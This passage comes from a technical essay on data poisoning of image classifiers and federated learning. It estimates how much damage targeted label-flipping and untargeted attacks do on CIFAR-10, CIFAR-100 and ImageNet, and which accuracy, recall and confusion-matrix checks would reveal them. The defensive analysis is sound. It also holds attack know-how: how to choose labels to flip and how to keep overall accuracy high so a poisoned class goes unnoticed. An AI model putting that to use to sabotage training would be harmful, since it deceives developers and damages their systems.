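CIFAR-10's test set is already large enough, while CIFAR-100's would have to be 64 times larger and ImageNet's nearly 700 times larger. At these sizes, the developer would have only a 50% chance of seeing the loss, and would need about twice as many images for an 80% chance.

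Even these figures are too low for the two larger datasets, because the formula assumes that a big enough test set would remove all the variation. Jordan estimates that ImageNet networks would still differ by a standard deviation of 0.034 points on unlimited test images. With that variation alone, the threshold would be 0.09 points. A developer comparing one clean model with one poisoned model could therefore miss the total loss of an ImageNet class with 76% recall, even with unlimited test images.

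Alternatively, one can train several models on each dataset and compare the averages. With a standard deviation of 0.10 points, 14 clean and 14 suspect models would lower the ImageNet threshold to about 0.074 points, just low enough to reveal the loss of that class. This is practical for small networks. Jordan (2024) calculates that confirming a change of 0.02 points on CIFAR-10 takes about 133 runs, or 11 hours on one graphics processor if each run takes five minutes. ImageNet requires much more computation. Picard had 1,000 processor-hours and still considered it impossible to train standard networks from scratch with enough seeds, although Jordan later trained a fairly small one 1,000 times.

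### When there is no clean model

All these calculations assume that the developer has a clean model, trained in the same way, for comparison, but often there isn't one. To make one, the developer would have to retrain without the poisoned examples, but usually doesn't know which they are, and Lanyon and colleagues describe retraining without the unwanted data as typically infeasible. The developer is more likely to compare the new model with the previous release or with a published score.

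Releases can differ in much more than the random seed. Bhojanapalli and colleagues note that developers continually retrain models as new data arrive and as they change the network or the training method. In their experiments, simply turning on weight decay, a common technique that discourages large parameter values, raised accuracy from 91.6% to 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.6% to 73.3% on CIFAR-100. The second gain is large enough to hide the complete failure of six classes of average accuracy.

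Longer training can also offset the accuracy lost to poisoning. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), training for 200 epochs instead of 100 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.89% to 94.22%. This gain of 1.33 percentage points is three times the threshold for a visible change. If a developer extended training in the same release that introduced the poisoned data, the poisoned model could easily score higher than its clean predecessor.

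Test images that look different from the training images make the comparison even noisier. Jordan tested the ImageNet networks on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes. Even with unlimited images of this kind, the estimated standard deviation between runs was 0.18 points, about five times the figure for ordinary ImageNet photographs. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares three versions of a model on ImageNet-R, with three seeds each. The narrowest of its 95% intervals for the difference between two versions ran from −0.62 to +0.82 points. With 200 classes, an average class accounts for only half a point of accuracy, so a model could misclassify every image in one class and the drop could still fall within that interval.

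Frequent retraining also produces false alarms. Over 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, Picard's worst run was one percentage point below the average, with no attacker involved. With the 95% threshold used here, about one clean comparison in 40 shows a drop large enough to look suspicious, so a company that retrained every week would see about one a year. Raising the threshold would prevent most of these alarms, but an attacker could then do more damage before anyone noticed.

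## Poisoning that lowers accuracy in every class, and the checks that catch it

An untargeted attacker wants to lower overall accuracy, so an attack that does serious harm causes a visible drop in overall accuracy, however many classes there are. Developers can use accuracy to screen new models, training examples and clients' updates. These checks catch strong untargeted attacks but miss mild ones, as well as many attacks that ruin accuracy on a single class.

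### Choosing labels and images that do the most damage

In the untargeted attack by El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, the attacker flips labels to push each training step as far as possible from the step that honest data would give. Their model is logistic regression, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. With two classes, changing an image's label from 0 to 1 adds that image's pixel values, divided by the number of images, to the training step. The attacker therefore multiplies each image's pixel values by the matching entries of the honest step and adds up the products. If the total is negative, adding the image's pixel values pushes against the honest step, so the attacker labels the image 1, and if the total is positive, the attacker labels it 0. The attacker starts with the images that have the most effect and stops when the budget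 runs out.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tried this on handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, and on airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10. Altering 0.1% of the labels cut test accuracy by about 6%. Altering 25% reduced the model to random guessing, which is right about half the time with two classes. With all ten classes, altering 5% of the labels cut accuracy by 10 to 19%.

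However, this attacker has unusual advantages. They can see the model's parameters and choose new labels for a fresh random subset of the data in each of the 200 epochs. At 0.1% per epoch, they can relabel about 18% of the images at some point during training. A contractor who delivers the labels once, before training, couldn't do this.

Fixed wrong labels do much less damage to deep networks. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) tested several attacks with poisoned data amounting to 3% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Plain label flipping lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, by only 0.16 points, from 94.95% to 94.79%. A likely explanation, offered by Zhao and colleagues, is that large networks can memorise poisoned examples without getting much worse on the others.

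Lu and colleagues' own attack lowered accuracy by 5.54 points, to 89.41%. It adds correctly labeled images, altered so that a network trained with them will have a high loss on held-out images. The effect of an added image on that loss is hard to calculate because the image affects it only by changing how the network trains. Their method estimates how the trained parameters would shift if the image changed slightly, then alters the image accordingly. For ResNet-18, the attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, while label flipping took almost no time.

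The damage can be far greater if the attacker controls all the data. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, altered every ImageNet training image, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They chose changes that made a network trained on clean data mistake each image for another class, such as a hen for an ostrich, but kept the label "hen". A new network trained on these images learned to associate features of ostriches with hens. Its accuracy on clean images was 1.45%, compared with 66.56% without the attack. When they poisoned only a fifth of the images, accuracy was 63.95%, 2.6 points lower than without the attack.

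### Comparing a new model with the old one

The simplest check is to test a new model against its predecessor before releasing it. Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow has a tool for this, described in *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*. It tests both models on the same data and marks the new one as "blessed" if its scores meet the developer's criteria. It calculates only overall scores unless the developer asks for particular subsets of the data. The sample settings require accuracy of at least 50% and allow a drop from the old model of at most one ten-billionth, which is effectively none.

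With a rule that strict, about half of all equally good clean models would fail by chance. On ImageNet, completely losing a class with 76% recall would raise the failure rate only from about 50% to 70%. If the developer instead allowed a drop of up to 0.28 points, the threshold for a visible drop on ImageNet, about 2.5% of clean models and about 8% of models that had lost the class would fail. A model that had lost one point in every class would almost always fail.

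### Rejecting training data that raise the error

A developer can also screen the data before training the full model. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008), which introduced the spam attack described earlier, proposed a check called "reject on negative impact", or RONI. To test an email, the developer draws 20 other emails for training and 50 for validation. The developer trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the email being tested, then counts how many more validation emails the second filter gets wrong. After five such draws, the developer discards the email if the average increase is large.

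Each attack email contained a long list of common words and caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average. Ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more. A threshold between those two numbers caught every attack email without rejecting any ordinary ones. The effect is so large because the suspect email is one of only 21 in the training set, instead of one of perhaps 10,000.

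RONI failed against a targeted version of the attack, in which a company sends spam containing words it expects in a competitor's bid. This makes the filter more likely to block the bid but has little effect on the validation emails, which are about other things. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tests a variant of RONI that measures each example's effect on one known mistake rather than on a validation set.

 

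*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that that variant helps only a defender who already knows the attacker's goal. Both versions can also miss examples that do damage only in combination.

RONI also takes a lot of computation, because the number of models to train grows in proportion to the data. With five draws per image, screening CIFAR-10 would take at least 250,000 small models. With a thousand classes, a sample of 20 training images can't include an example of each, so the defender would need much larger samples, and each suspect image would then have less effect.

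### Rejecting updates from clients

In federated learning, the server can't see the clients' data, but it can test the model updates they send. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) adapts RONI to this setting under the name "error-rate-based rejection". For each client, the server combines the updates with and without that client's, then compares the error rates of the two resulting models on a small validation set. It discards the updates that raise the error most. The number discarded equals the assumed maximum number of malicious clients.

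In the experiment, 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, trained logistic regression on MNIST. The malicious clients sent specially constructed parameters, which is a stronger attack than poisoning their data. The server had 100 validation images.

| How the server combined updates | Error without attack | Error under attack | With error-rate check | With loss check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average after removing extreme values | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
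| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The error-rate check hardly helped in one case and did harm in the other, possibly because the server discarded updates from honest clients. A similar check that used the loss worked much better. With 100 validation images, the error rate can change only in steps of one percentage point, and one client in a hundred rarely changes the combined model's error rate by that much. The loss also changes when the model's confidence shifts slightly.

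Neither check is well suited to detecting an attack on one class out of many. A random sample of 100 ImageNet images has about a 90% chance of containing none from the source class, and then the failure of that class can't raise the validation error. A larger validation set would include the class, but only as about 1/K of the images, where K is the number of classes. The class has the same weight in the average loss, although the loss on a single image has no upper limit. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.1% on every source image, the loss on each is 6.9. That adds about 0.69 to the average loss with ten classes, which would be hard to miss, but only 0.007 with a thousand.

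### The same budget, spent in two ways

Suppose an attacker can poison as many training examples as one class contains, and the developer compares the new model's overall accuracy with a clean model's. The attacker could use all the poisoned examples on one class or spread them over all classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, as a share of the training data | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
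| Smallest visible drop | 0.42 points | 0.64 points | 0.28 points |
| Drop if one class of average recall fails completely | 9.5 points | 0.73 points | 0.076 points |
| Drop from an optimised untargeted attack | 18 points | 1.8 points | 0.18 points |
| Drop from untargeted label flipping | 0.5 points | 0.05 points | 0.005 points |

The accuracy losses in the two untargeted rows are rough guesses. They are scaled from the losses that Lu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with a 3% poisoning budget, assuming that damage is proportional to the budget and doesn't otherwise depend on the dataset.

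On CIFAR-10, the developer would easily notice both the single-class attack and the optimised untargeted one. On ImageNet, the developer would usually miss both. The untargeted attack would have caused only about 92 extra mistakes in 50,000 images, or fewer than one for every ten classes. The single-class attack would have made the model fail on the entire source class with 38 extra mistakes.

An untargeted attacker has to poison more data to do more harm, and the damage becomes visible once it reaches 0.28 points. This threshold does not limit how much damage to a single ImageNet class can go unnoticed.

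### How easy untargeted attacks are to detect

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) contrasted their own attack, which changes the prediction for a single image, with older attacks, which they said reduced test accuracy indiscriminately, "making them easy to detect". NIST took a similar view in 2025, but said that untargeted attacks are "usually detectable" because they cause a large drop in standard scores. That reasoning applies only to attacks that succeed in lowering those scores substantially.

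Many of these attacks lower accuracy only slightly. Label flipping lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.16 points, which is well within chance variation. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, malicious clients who only flipped labels changed a neural network's error rate on MNIST by no more than one point. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the order of the training examples, so a developer who looked for wrong labels would find none. Putting 75 chosen examples first lowered MNIST accuracy after one epoch from 92.96% to 91.95%.

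Even a 0.3-point loss of accuracy means 3,000 more mistakes per million images. An attacker who caused that loss in each of ten releases would lower accuracy by 3 points, and each release might still pass a comparison with the one before. A developer can catch the accumulated loss by also comparing each release with a fixed older model.

Even when accuracy clearly drops, a developer can't tell from the drop alone what caused it or which examples to remove. When Fowl and colleagues poisoned a fifth of ImageNet, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, but leaving those images out also lowered it by 1.9 points. A developer who saw the drop could easily blame a shortage of data, a bad training setting or a faulty batch of photographs.

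A developer who discovers poisoning only when testing the finished model has already used the computing power to train it and must use more to retrain it. NIST notes that detecting an attack during testing or deployment may be less desirable for developers than preventing it during training. Checking clients' updates in every round avoids some of this waste, but it can slow learning because the server may mistake honest updates based on unfamiliar new data for malicious ones.

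## Experiments that relabel one class as another

When researchers relabel one class out of ten as another, overall accuracy often falls by less than the losses in the relabelled class would predict, because other classes improve. But in the clearest experiment, overall accuracy fell by almost 10 points, the most that losses in one class out of ten can cause. No study with 100 or more classes seems to have relabelled a single class and reported both overall accuracy and recall for the relabelled class, so the argument that this kind of poisoning is harder to detect on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet rests mostly on arithmetic.

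### Dogs relabelled as cats

Tolpegin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10's training images evenly among their 50 simulated clients, so each client had 1,000 images, including about 100 of dogs. They made between 2% and 50% of the clients malicious. Those clients relabelled all their dog images as cats and otherwise trained normally. Training lasted 200 rounds, and each result is an average over ten runs.

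| Malicious clients | Share of all training labels changed | Loss of dog recall | Loss of accuracy from dogs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4% | 3.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 1% | 7.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 2% | 25.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 3% | 49.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 40% | 4% | 69.2 points | 6.9 points |

When 40% of clients were malicious, the final model recognised no dogs at all, and overall accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.4%. This 3.9-point drop is well below the maximum of 10 points for one class in ten, partly because the clean model recognised only 69.2% of dogs, so losing them all could lower accuracy by only 6.9 points.

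In a test set of 10,000 images, the model misclassified the 692 dogs it used to get right, but its total number of correct answers fell by only 390. It must therefore have gained about 300 correct answers, or 3 points of accuracy, in other classes. Most of these were probably cats, because a model that almost never answers "dog" can't mistake many cats for dogs. In the weaker attack with 10% malicious clients, cat recall rose by 3 points, while the other eight classes together gained only 0.17.

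On CIFAR-10, a developer with a clean model for comparison would easily notice a drop of 3.9 points. With 4% malicious clients, the loss on dogs could lower accuracy by only 0.3 points, less than the 0.42 needed to distinguish it from chance variation. If the strongest attack changed recall by the same amounts on CIFAR-100, accuracy would fall by 0.39 points, less than the 0.64 needed there, even though the model would have lost a whole class.

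The attack did not work best on the classes that a clean model already confuses. The clean model rarely mistook airplanes for birds, yet relabelling airplanes as birds lowered airplane recall by 73 points when 40% of clients were malicious, slightly more than dog recall fell. On Fashion-MNIST, relabelling coats as shirts generally did more damage than relabelling shirts as T-shirts, although the clean model confused shirts with T-shirts more than twice as often. This suggests that an attacker facing a thousand classes would not be limited to the small fraction of pairs that look alike.

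The damage varies between datasets. With 30% malicious clients, dog recall on CIFAR-10 fell to 19.7%, while coat recall on Fashion-MNIST was still 58.2%.

### Poisoning early or late in training

The timing of the poisoning also mattered. When malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, source recall dropped and then recovered, and the final model was about as good as a clean one. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to recover.

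When the malicious clients took part only after round 75, source recall fluctuated sharply, depending on how many of them the server happened to pick each round. If a round had three or four more malicious clients than the one before, recall could fall by 40 to 60 points. It could recover just as quickly when their number fell.

The last round is therefore especially important. In the dog attack, final dog recall averaged 57.5% when at least one malicious client took part in that round and 73.1% when none did. The average difference was 12 points across the three CIFAR-10 attacks and 24 across the three on Fashion-MNIST. With five malicious clients out of 50, the server picks none of them in about 58% of rounds, so a developer could get a nearly clean model by luck. An attacker can improve the odds by keeping malicious devices online when honest ones are not. When Tolpegin and colleagues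 made malicious clients more available than honest ones, source recall fell by more than 20 points in some settings, with as few as 10% of all clients malicious.

With ten classes, such a swing can move overall accuracy by 4 to 6 points from one round to the next, and a server that tested the model after every round would probably detect it. The same swing in a model with a thousand classes would change overall accuracy too little to stand out.

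### Circles relabelled as donuts

The experiment in *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) comes much closer to the ceiling. It used doodles from an online drawing game, sorted into ten classes such as circle, star, cloud and donut. Perifanis and Pavlidis first trained a small network on clean drawings until it reached 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients then continued the training for 50 rounds, but they could change only the last layer, which holds 1.3% of the network's parameters. Malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts.

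Some clients had many more circles than others, so five malicious clients could relabel fewer circles than three did. The table is ordered by the share of circles relabelled.

| Malicious clients (of 10) | Training circles relabelled | Test circles classified as donuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
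| 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

When the clients relabelled every circle, accuracy fell by 9.70 points. Circles made up a tenth of the 5,000 test drawings, so, as Perifanis and Pavlidis point out, no longer recognising 97.8% of them should lower accuracy by 9.78 points. The same calculation roughly holds for the attack with three malicious clients, where the share of circles classified as donuts rose by 12 points. It gives a loss of 1.2 points, and accuracy fell by 1.14.

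Gains in other classes hardly offset the loss here, presumably because the model was already right on nearly 98% of drawings and had little room to improve. The CIFAR-10 model had more room, since it was wrong on more than a fifth of its test images.

The successful attack required every client to be malicious, which isn't very realistic in federated learning, but a contractor who supplied all the labels for a central dataset could do the same thing. Weaker versions of the attack mostly failed. Five malicious clients who held half of all the training data had no effect, because they held only about a fifth of the circles.

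Each setting had only one run, so small differences in accuracy mean little. The attack may also have been unusually hard to carry out, because 403 of the 500 test circles were among the clean drawings the network first learned from, and the clients couldn't change the layers that turn a drawing into features.

### Adding altered images

Attackers can also add new images to the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues trained a network to produce fake handwritten digits, labelled "5", that would fool a second network and increase the errors of a third. The second network learned to tell the fakes from real 5s, and the third learned to separate 3s from 5s using both real and fake digits. The resulting digits looked like 5s but shared some features with 3s.

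They then tested the fakes on a separate classifier trained on 10,000 examples of all ten digits. When the fakes made up 4% of the data, the share of 3s misclassified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, and recall for 3s fell by up to 11 points. Since about a tenth of the test digits are 3s, an 11-point drop should lower overall accuracy by about 1.1 points. This is consistent with Muñoz-González and colleagues' description of the rise in overall error as slight.

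In tests with only 3s and 5s, they also compared the fakes with label flipping. They flipped the labels of the digits whose flipped labels would be hardest to spot, but this caused more 3s to be read as 5s and more 5s to be read as 3s. The fakes increased errors in only one direction. An attacker who wants to keep overall accuracy high should prefer the fakes, since errors in the other direction lower accuracy without helping the attack.

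Zhao and Lao's attack on CIFAR-10 trucks, which lowered truck recall by 51 points, also used altered images. The attack changes each truck image to raise the network's score for "truck" and lower its score for "airplane", then labels the image "airplane". The idea is that the network has to change more to fit a wrong label if nothing about the image looks like an airplane. To protect accuracy on the other nine classes, the poisoned data also include correctly labeled images of those classes, altered to strengthen the features of their own class.

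Zhao and Lao also tried relabelling truck images without altering them. Truck recall fell by only 8 points. The other nine classes gained a net 5 points of recall between them, so overall accuracy fell by about 0.3 points, too little to stand out from ordinary variation. Some of those gains may have come from the extra training. The altered images reduced truck recall by about six times as much, but they lowered overall accuracy by 5.5 points, about 18 times as much, which would be obvious.

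### Forty-eight trucks relabelled as cars

Dahme's result looks best for an attacker. The poisoned model classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The attack needed only 48 relabelled trucks, or 0.5% of the roughly 9,600 recordings. Because trucks were rare, overall accuracy would be expected to fall only slightly, but it is harder to explain why it didn't fall at all.

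The attack changed few labels, but they covered 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training data. The test set was also small. The published percentages are consistent with 39 test trucks, in which case each truck changes the attack success rate by 2.6 percentage points. With only three seeds, the 95% interval for that rate ran from 88.4% to 100%.

Dahme doesn't report how many trucks the clean model recognised. If the model recognised 90% of them, losing nearly all of those should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.3 points. Accuracy could have stayed the same in at least two ways.

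The clean model may have been poor at recognising trucks, in which case poisoning could not have lowered its accuracy on them by much. Cars were so common that a program that always answered "car" would have scored 84.4%, only 3.2 points less than the clean model. If the clean model recognised 95% of cars, its average recall on the other five classes was only about 48%. However, Dahme reports that the clean model classified about 0% of trucks as cars, so it must have classified the trucks it missed as other classes, such as buses.

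Alternatively, gains on cars may have offset the loss. An increase in car recall of less than 3 points would be enough to cancel a loss of 2.3 points on trucks. Without the clean and poisoned confusion matrices, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

The results for larger attacks are also odd. Relabelling 96 trucks gave an attack success rate of 94.9%, no higher than relabelling 48. For the largest attack, Dahme lists 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training data contained. Dahme suggests that the first 48 changes left too few correctly labelled trucks for the model to learn from, but about 134 remained. Another run that deleted 48 trucks instead of relabelling them would have been useful. If the model had then misclassified just as many trucks, the wrong labels would not have been the cause.

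The experiment is consistent with the limit set by the trucks' share of the data. It is weak evidence that an attacker can make a model stop recognising a class it had recognised well without any change in overall accuracy.

### Measured and predicted losses

The table compares the experiments in which attackers changed only the labels of training examples. The predicted drop in accuracy is the source class's share of the test set multiplied by its loss of recall. For circles, the loss of recall is estimated from the attack success rate.

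| Experiment | Source labels changed | Loss of source recall | Predicted drop in accuracy | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues, dogs as cats | 40% | 69 points | 6.9 points | 3.9 points |
| Zhao and Lao, trucks as airplanes | about 50%, in retraining only | 8 points | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, circles as donuts | 64% | about 12 points | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
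| Perifanis and Pavlidis, circles as donuts | 100% | about 98 points | 9.8 points | 9.7 points |
| Dahme, trucks as cars | 26% | not reported | at most 2.7 points | none |

In all these cases, accuracy fell by no more than predicted. The gap between the predicted and actual change was small for the very accurate sketch model and large for the CIFAR-10 models, which had more errors to correct. A developer with a weaker model therefore gets less warning from overall accuracy, because the source class has less recall to lose and the other classes have more to gain.

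The experiments differ on how many labels an attacker has to change. Perifanis and Pavlidis argue that training fits the pooled labels of all clients, so the model should favour "donut" for circles only when most circles have that label. By that reasoning, relabelling 40% of dogs or 26% of trucks shouldn't be enough.

Several things could explain the difference. Cars outnumbered trucks by about 31 to 1, so Dahme's model may have tended to predict "car" for ambiguous images. Dogs look like cats, so a typical dog photograph resembles many genuine cat photographs as well as the mislabelled dogs. But airplanes don't look much like birds, and they lost 73 points at the same 40%. Tolpegin and colleagues also averaged updates from only five clients per round, so when 40% of clients are malicious, they form a majority in about 31% of rounds. That still wouldn't explain why dog recall averaged 0%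 over ten runs. The fraction of a class that an attacker must relabel seems to depend heavily on the training setup, and none of these studies varied the setup enough to show how.

### Experiments with 100 or more classes

Studies with ten classes often report both overall accuracy and the result for the source class. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) also reports both, with 7s relabelled as 1s and dogs as cats. There appear to be no comparable studies with 100 or more classes, although several come close.

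In *STAR-FL*, Tabassum and Wu (2026) attacked a CIFAR-100 model trained by 20 clients, 30% of them malicious. The malicious clients stamped a small plus sign on their pictures of beds, relabelled them as beetles and scaled up their model updates so that these had more influence. Without a defence, the model's overall accuracy was 59.25%, compared with 59.31% for the clean model, but it classified 52% of beds with the plus sign as beetles.

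The attack was a backdoor, so this isn't the missing result. Accuracy was measured on images without the plus sign, so it doesn't include the 52% failure rate. The result would look much the same with fewer classes. On Fashion-MNIST, which has ten, the same kind of backdoor worked on every stamped image of a sandal, and accuracy fell by only 0.19 points. For CIFAR-100, Tabassum and Wu don't report recall for images of beds without the plus sign. Unless other classes improved, it can't have fallen by more than about 6 points, because overall accuracy fell by only 0.06 points, or six images.

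*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) introduced FLIP, the attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, and also tested it on two datasets with more classes, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. It too measured success on images with a trigger. On CIFAR-100, the source was a group of five related classes with 2,500 training images in total, so even if the attack worked without the trigger, it could lower overall accuracy by at most 5 points, instead of 1 for a single class.

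*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) includes a trigger-free label-flipping attack on CIFAR-100, but reports only overall accuracy. With the paper's own method of combining updates, accuracy was 42.27% with 10% malicious clients and 37.50% with 40%. With several other methods, it fell to about 1%, no better than guessing. Misclassifying every example of one class out of 100 would lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the attack must have damaged many classes.

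Research on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining from scratch, comes closest to plain relabelling. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues proposed a test that begins by poisoning a model. The tester takes equal numbers of images from two classes, swaps their labels and trains the model on the result. An unlearning method then has to remove the confusion. The test counts how many images from either class the model still labels as the other. Mistakes involving any other class don't count, so a ten-class model that guessed at random would have an ordinary error rate of 90% but only 10% by this measure.

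*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) used this test on cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and on maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100. It scores the affected classes separately from the rest of the data, which is the breakdown needed here, but it compares models before and after unlearning to find which method repairs them best. A developer who wants to know whether poisoning would show up needs to compare a clean model with a poisoned one. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also swaps labels on CIFAR-100, with up to 500 images to be forgotten, and also measures how well unlearning works. Swapping labels in both directions damages two classes, so on CIFAR-100 it can lower overall accuracy by at most 2 points instead of 1.

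The only single-class result on ImageNet seems to be Zhao and Lao's loss of 62 points. They retrained a trained network on 1,000 clean images, an average of one per class, and 100 poisoned ones. They published the spread of changes across the thousand classes for this attack, but not the overall accuracy. In a different attack, which aimed to make the network give the same answer for every image, retraining on a single altered image lowered overall accuracy from 74.87% to 6.73%. That drop is about a thousand times as large as the single class's contribution to the change in overall accuracy in the first attack.

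The class-share formula holds despite these gaps because it follows from the definition of accuracy. But the gains or losses in the other 99 or 999 classes when an attacker relabels one remain unmeasured. In the ten-class experiments, changes in the other classes ranged from almost nothing to nearly two thirds of the source class's loss, so they could matter just as much with more classes.

The experiment would not take much compute on CIFAR-100. A researcher could relabel all 500 training images of one class, then train ten networks on the poisoned data and ten on clean data. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.23 points, the average drop in overall accuracy would be accurate to within about 0.2 points. For a class with 73% recall, the predicted drop is 0.73 points if nothing else changes. A drop of 1.5 points would mean the damage had spread to other classes, and a drop of 0.3 would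 mean gains in other classes had offset more than half of the predicted loss.

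## Checking each class separately, with ten classes and with a thousand

A developer who checks each class separately can usually tell when a model has stopped recognising one of them, even if there are a thousand. These checks become less sensitive as K, the number of classes, grows. On CIFAR-10 they can detect a drop of about 2 points in one class's recall, but on ImageNet the drop has to be at least 16 to 20 points or so. Overall accuracy can't reveal even the complete failure of one ImageNet class.

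### What recall and the confusion matrix reveal

Checking each class's recall takes almost no extra work, because the developer already has a prediction for every test image and only has to count the correct ones by class. In Tolpegin and colleagues' airplane-to-bird attack, the drop in overall accuracy was barely distinguishable from chance, but the 6-point drop in airplane recall would have been clear. The confusion matrix also shows which classes the misclassified airplanes were assigned to.

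According to Dahme's table of safeguards, a confusion matrix can catch the relabelled trucks but overall accuracy can't. That seems right, because if the test set had 39 trucks, the poisoned model classified about 37 of them as cars. Dahme also says a confusion matrix can't catch a backdoor, which is true of backdoors that don't lower recall on ordinary images. But in Dahme's backdoor experiment, the model misclassified 94.9% of trucks with or without the trigger, so a confusion matrix would have caught that attack too.

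### More cells and fewer images

Two things make the confusion matrix harder to use on the larger datasets. The first is that each class has fewer test images. A dataset with more classes could have as many images per class, but someone would have to collect and label them all.

The other difficulty is the number of source-target pairs an attacker could choose. Each of the K classes can be confused with K − 1 others, which makes K(K − 1) pairs, or 90 for CIFAR-10, 9,900 for CIFAR-100 and 999,000 for ImageNet. If a defender checks all of ImageNet's pairs, a few will look alarming by chance.

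On the other hand, ordinary errors are spread more thinly when there are more cells. A CIFAR-10 model with 94.4% accuracy gets about 56 of every 1,000 images in a class wrong, an average of about six for each of the nine wrong classes. An ImageNet model with 76.6% accuracy gets about 12 of a class's 50 test images wrong, spread over 999 possible wrong classes. Finding ten of those 12 in the same cell would be very unusual for most pairs of classes.

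### A test for every pair of classes

A binomial test can combine these effects. Suppose a clean model confuses the source class with the target class at a rate p, and the test set has n images of the source class. If the images are independent, the probability of at least c such confusions is

P(X ≥ c) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = c to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. The developer raises an alarm when the observed count would be too improbable for a clean model.

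If the developer accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm for each pair, there could be thousands of false alarms on ImageNet. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of pairs. The chance of any false alarm in the whole matrix is then at most 5%. The table uses an ordinary confusion rate of 2%.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-target pairs | 90 | 9,900 | 999,000 |
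| Permitted chance of a false alarm per pair | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 198,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| Test images of the source class | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Expected confusions without an attack | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Confusions needed for an alarm | 37 | 12 | 11 |
| The same, as a share of the class | 3.7% | 12% | 22% |

To reach the alarm threshold, an attack has to raise the confusion rate from 2% to 3.7% on CIFAR-10, and to 22% on ImageNet. At those rates, the developer would notice the attack only about half the time. For an 80% chance of noticing it, the rates would have to be about 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and 26% on ImageNet.

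For ImageNet, the correction is stricter than it needs to be. A class with 76% recall has only 24% of its images misclassified, so at most 12 of its 999 possible wrong labels can each have a rate of 2%. If no pair had a rate above 2%, nine confusions would be enough for an alarm instead of 11.

A rate of 2% is also high for most pairs. If errors were spread evenly, the ordinary rates would be about 0.6% on CIFAR-10, 0.3% on CIFAR-100 and 0.02% on ImageNet, and it would take 17, 6 and 4 misclassified images, respectively, to trigger an alarm. But the developer rarely knows the true rate for a particular ImageNet pair. If a clean model confuses none of the 50 images, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Assuming 6% would raise the threshold to 16 images, which is still fewer than half of the images an attacker would need to move to make the class fail completely.

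### A test of recall

The developer can also compare each class's recall between a clean model and a suspect one. This takes only K comparisons, one per class, and it works even if the attack scatters the source images over many wrong classes.

The two models will differ a little by chance. If a class has n test images, and exactly one of two clean models is right on a share d of them, the difference between the models' recall on that class has a standard deviation of √(d/n). Using the values of d from Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 4.1 on CIFAR-100 and 4.2 on ImageNet. The developer should divide a 5% false-alarm rate by the number of classes, which puts the alarm thresholds at 2.6, 3.3 and 3.9 standard deviations, respectively.

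Here are the losses of recall each check can reveal. The rows for pairs assume that all newly misclassified images go to the target class.

| Smallest visible loss of source recall | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 4.2 points | 64 points | impossible |
| Recall of each class | 1.8 points | 13 points | 16 points |
| Each pair, with an ordinary confusion rate of 2% | 1.7 points | 10 points | 20 points |
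| Each pair, with an ordinary confusion rate of 20% | 4.3 points | 20 points | 36 points |

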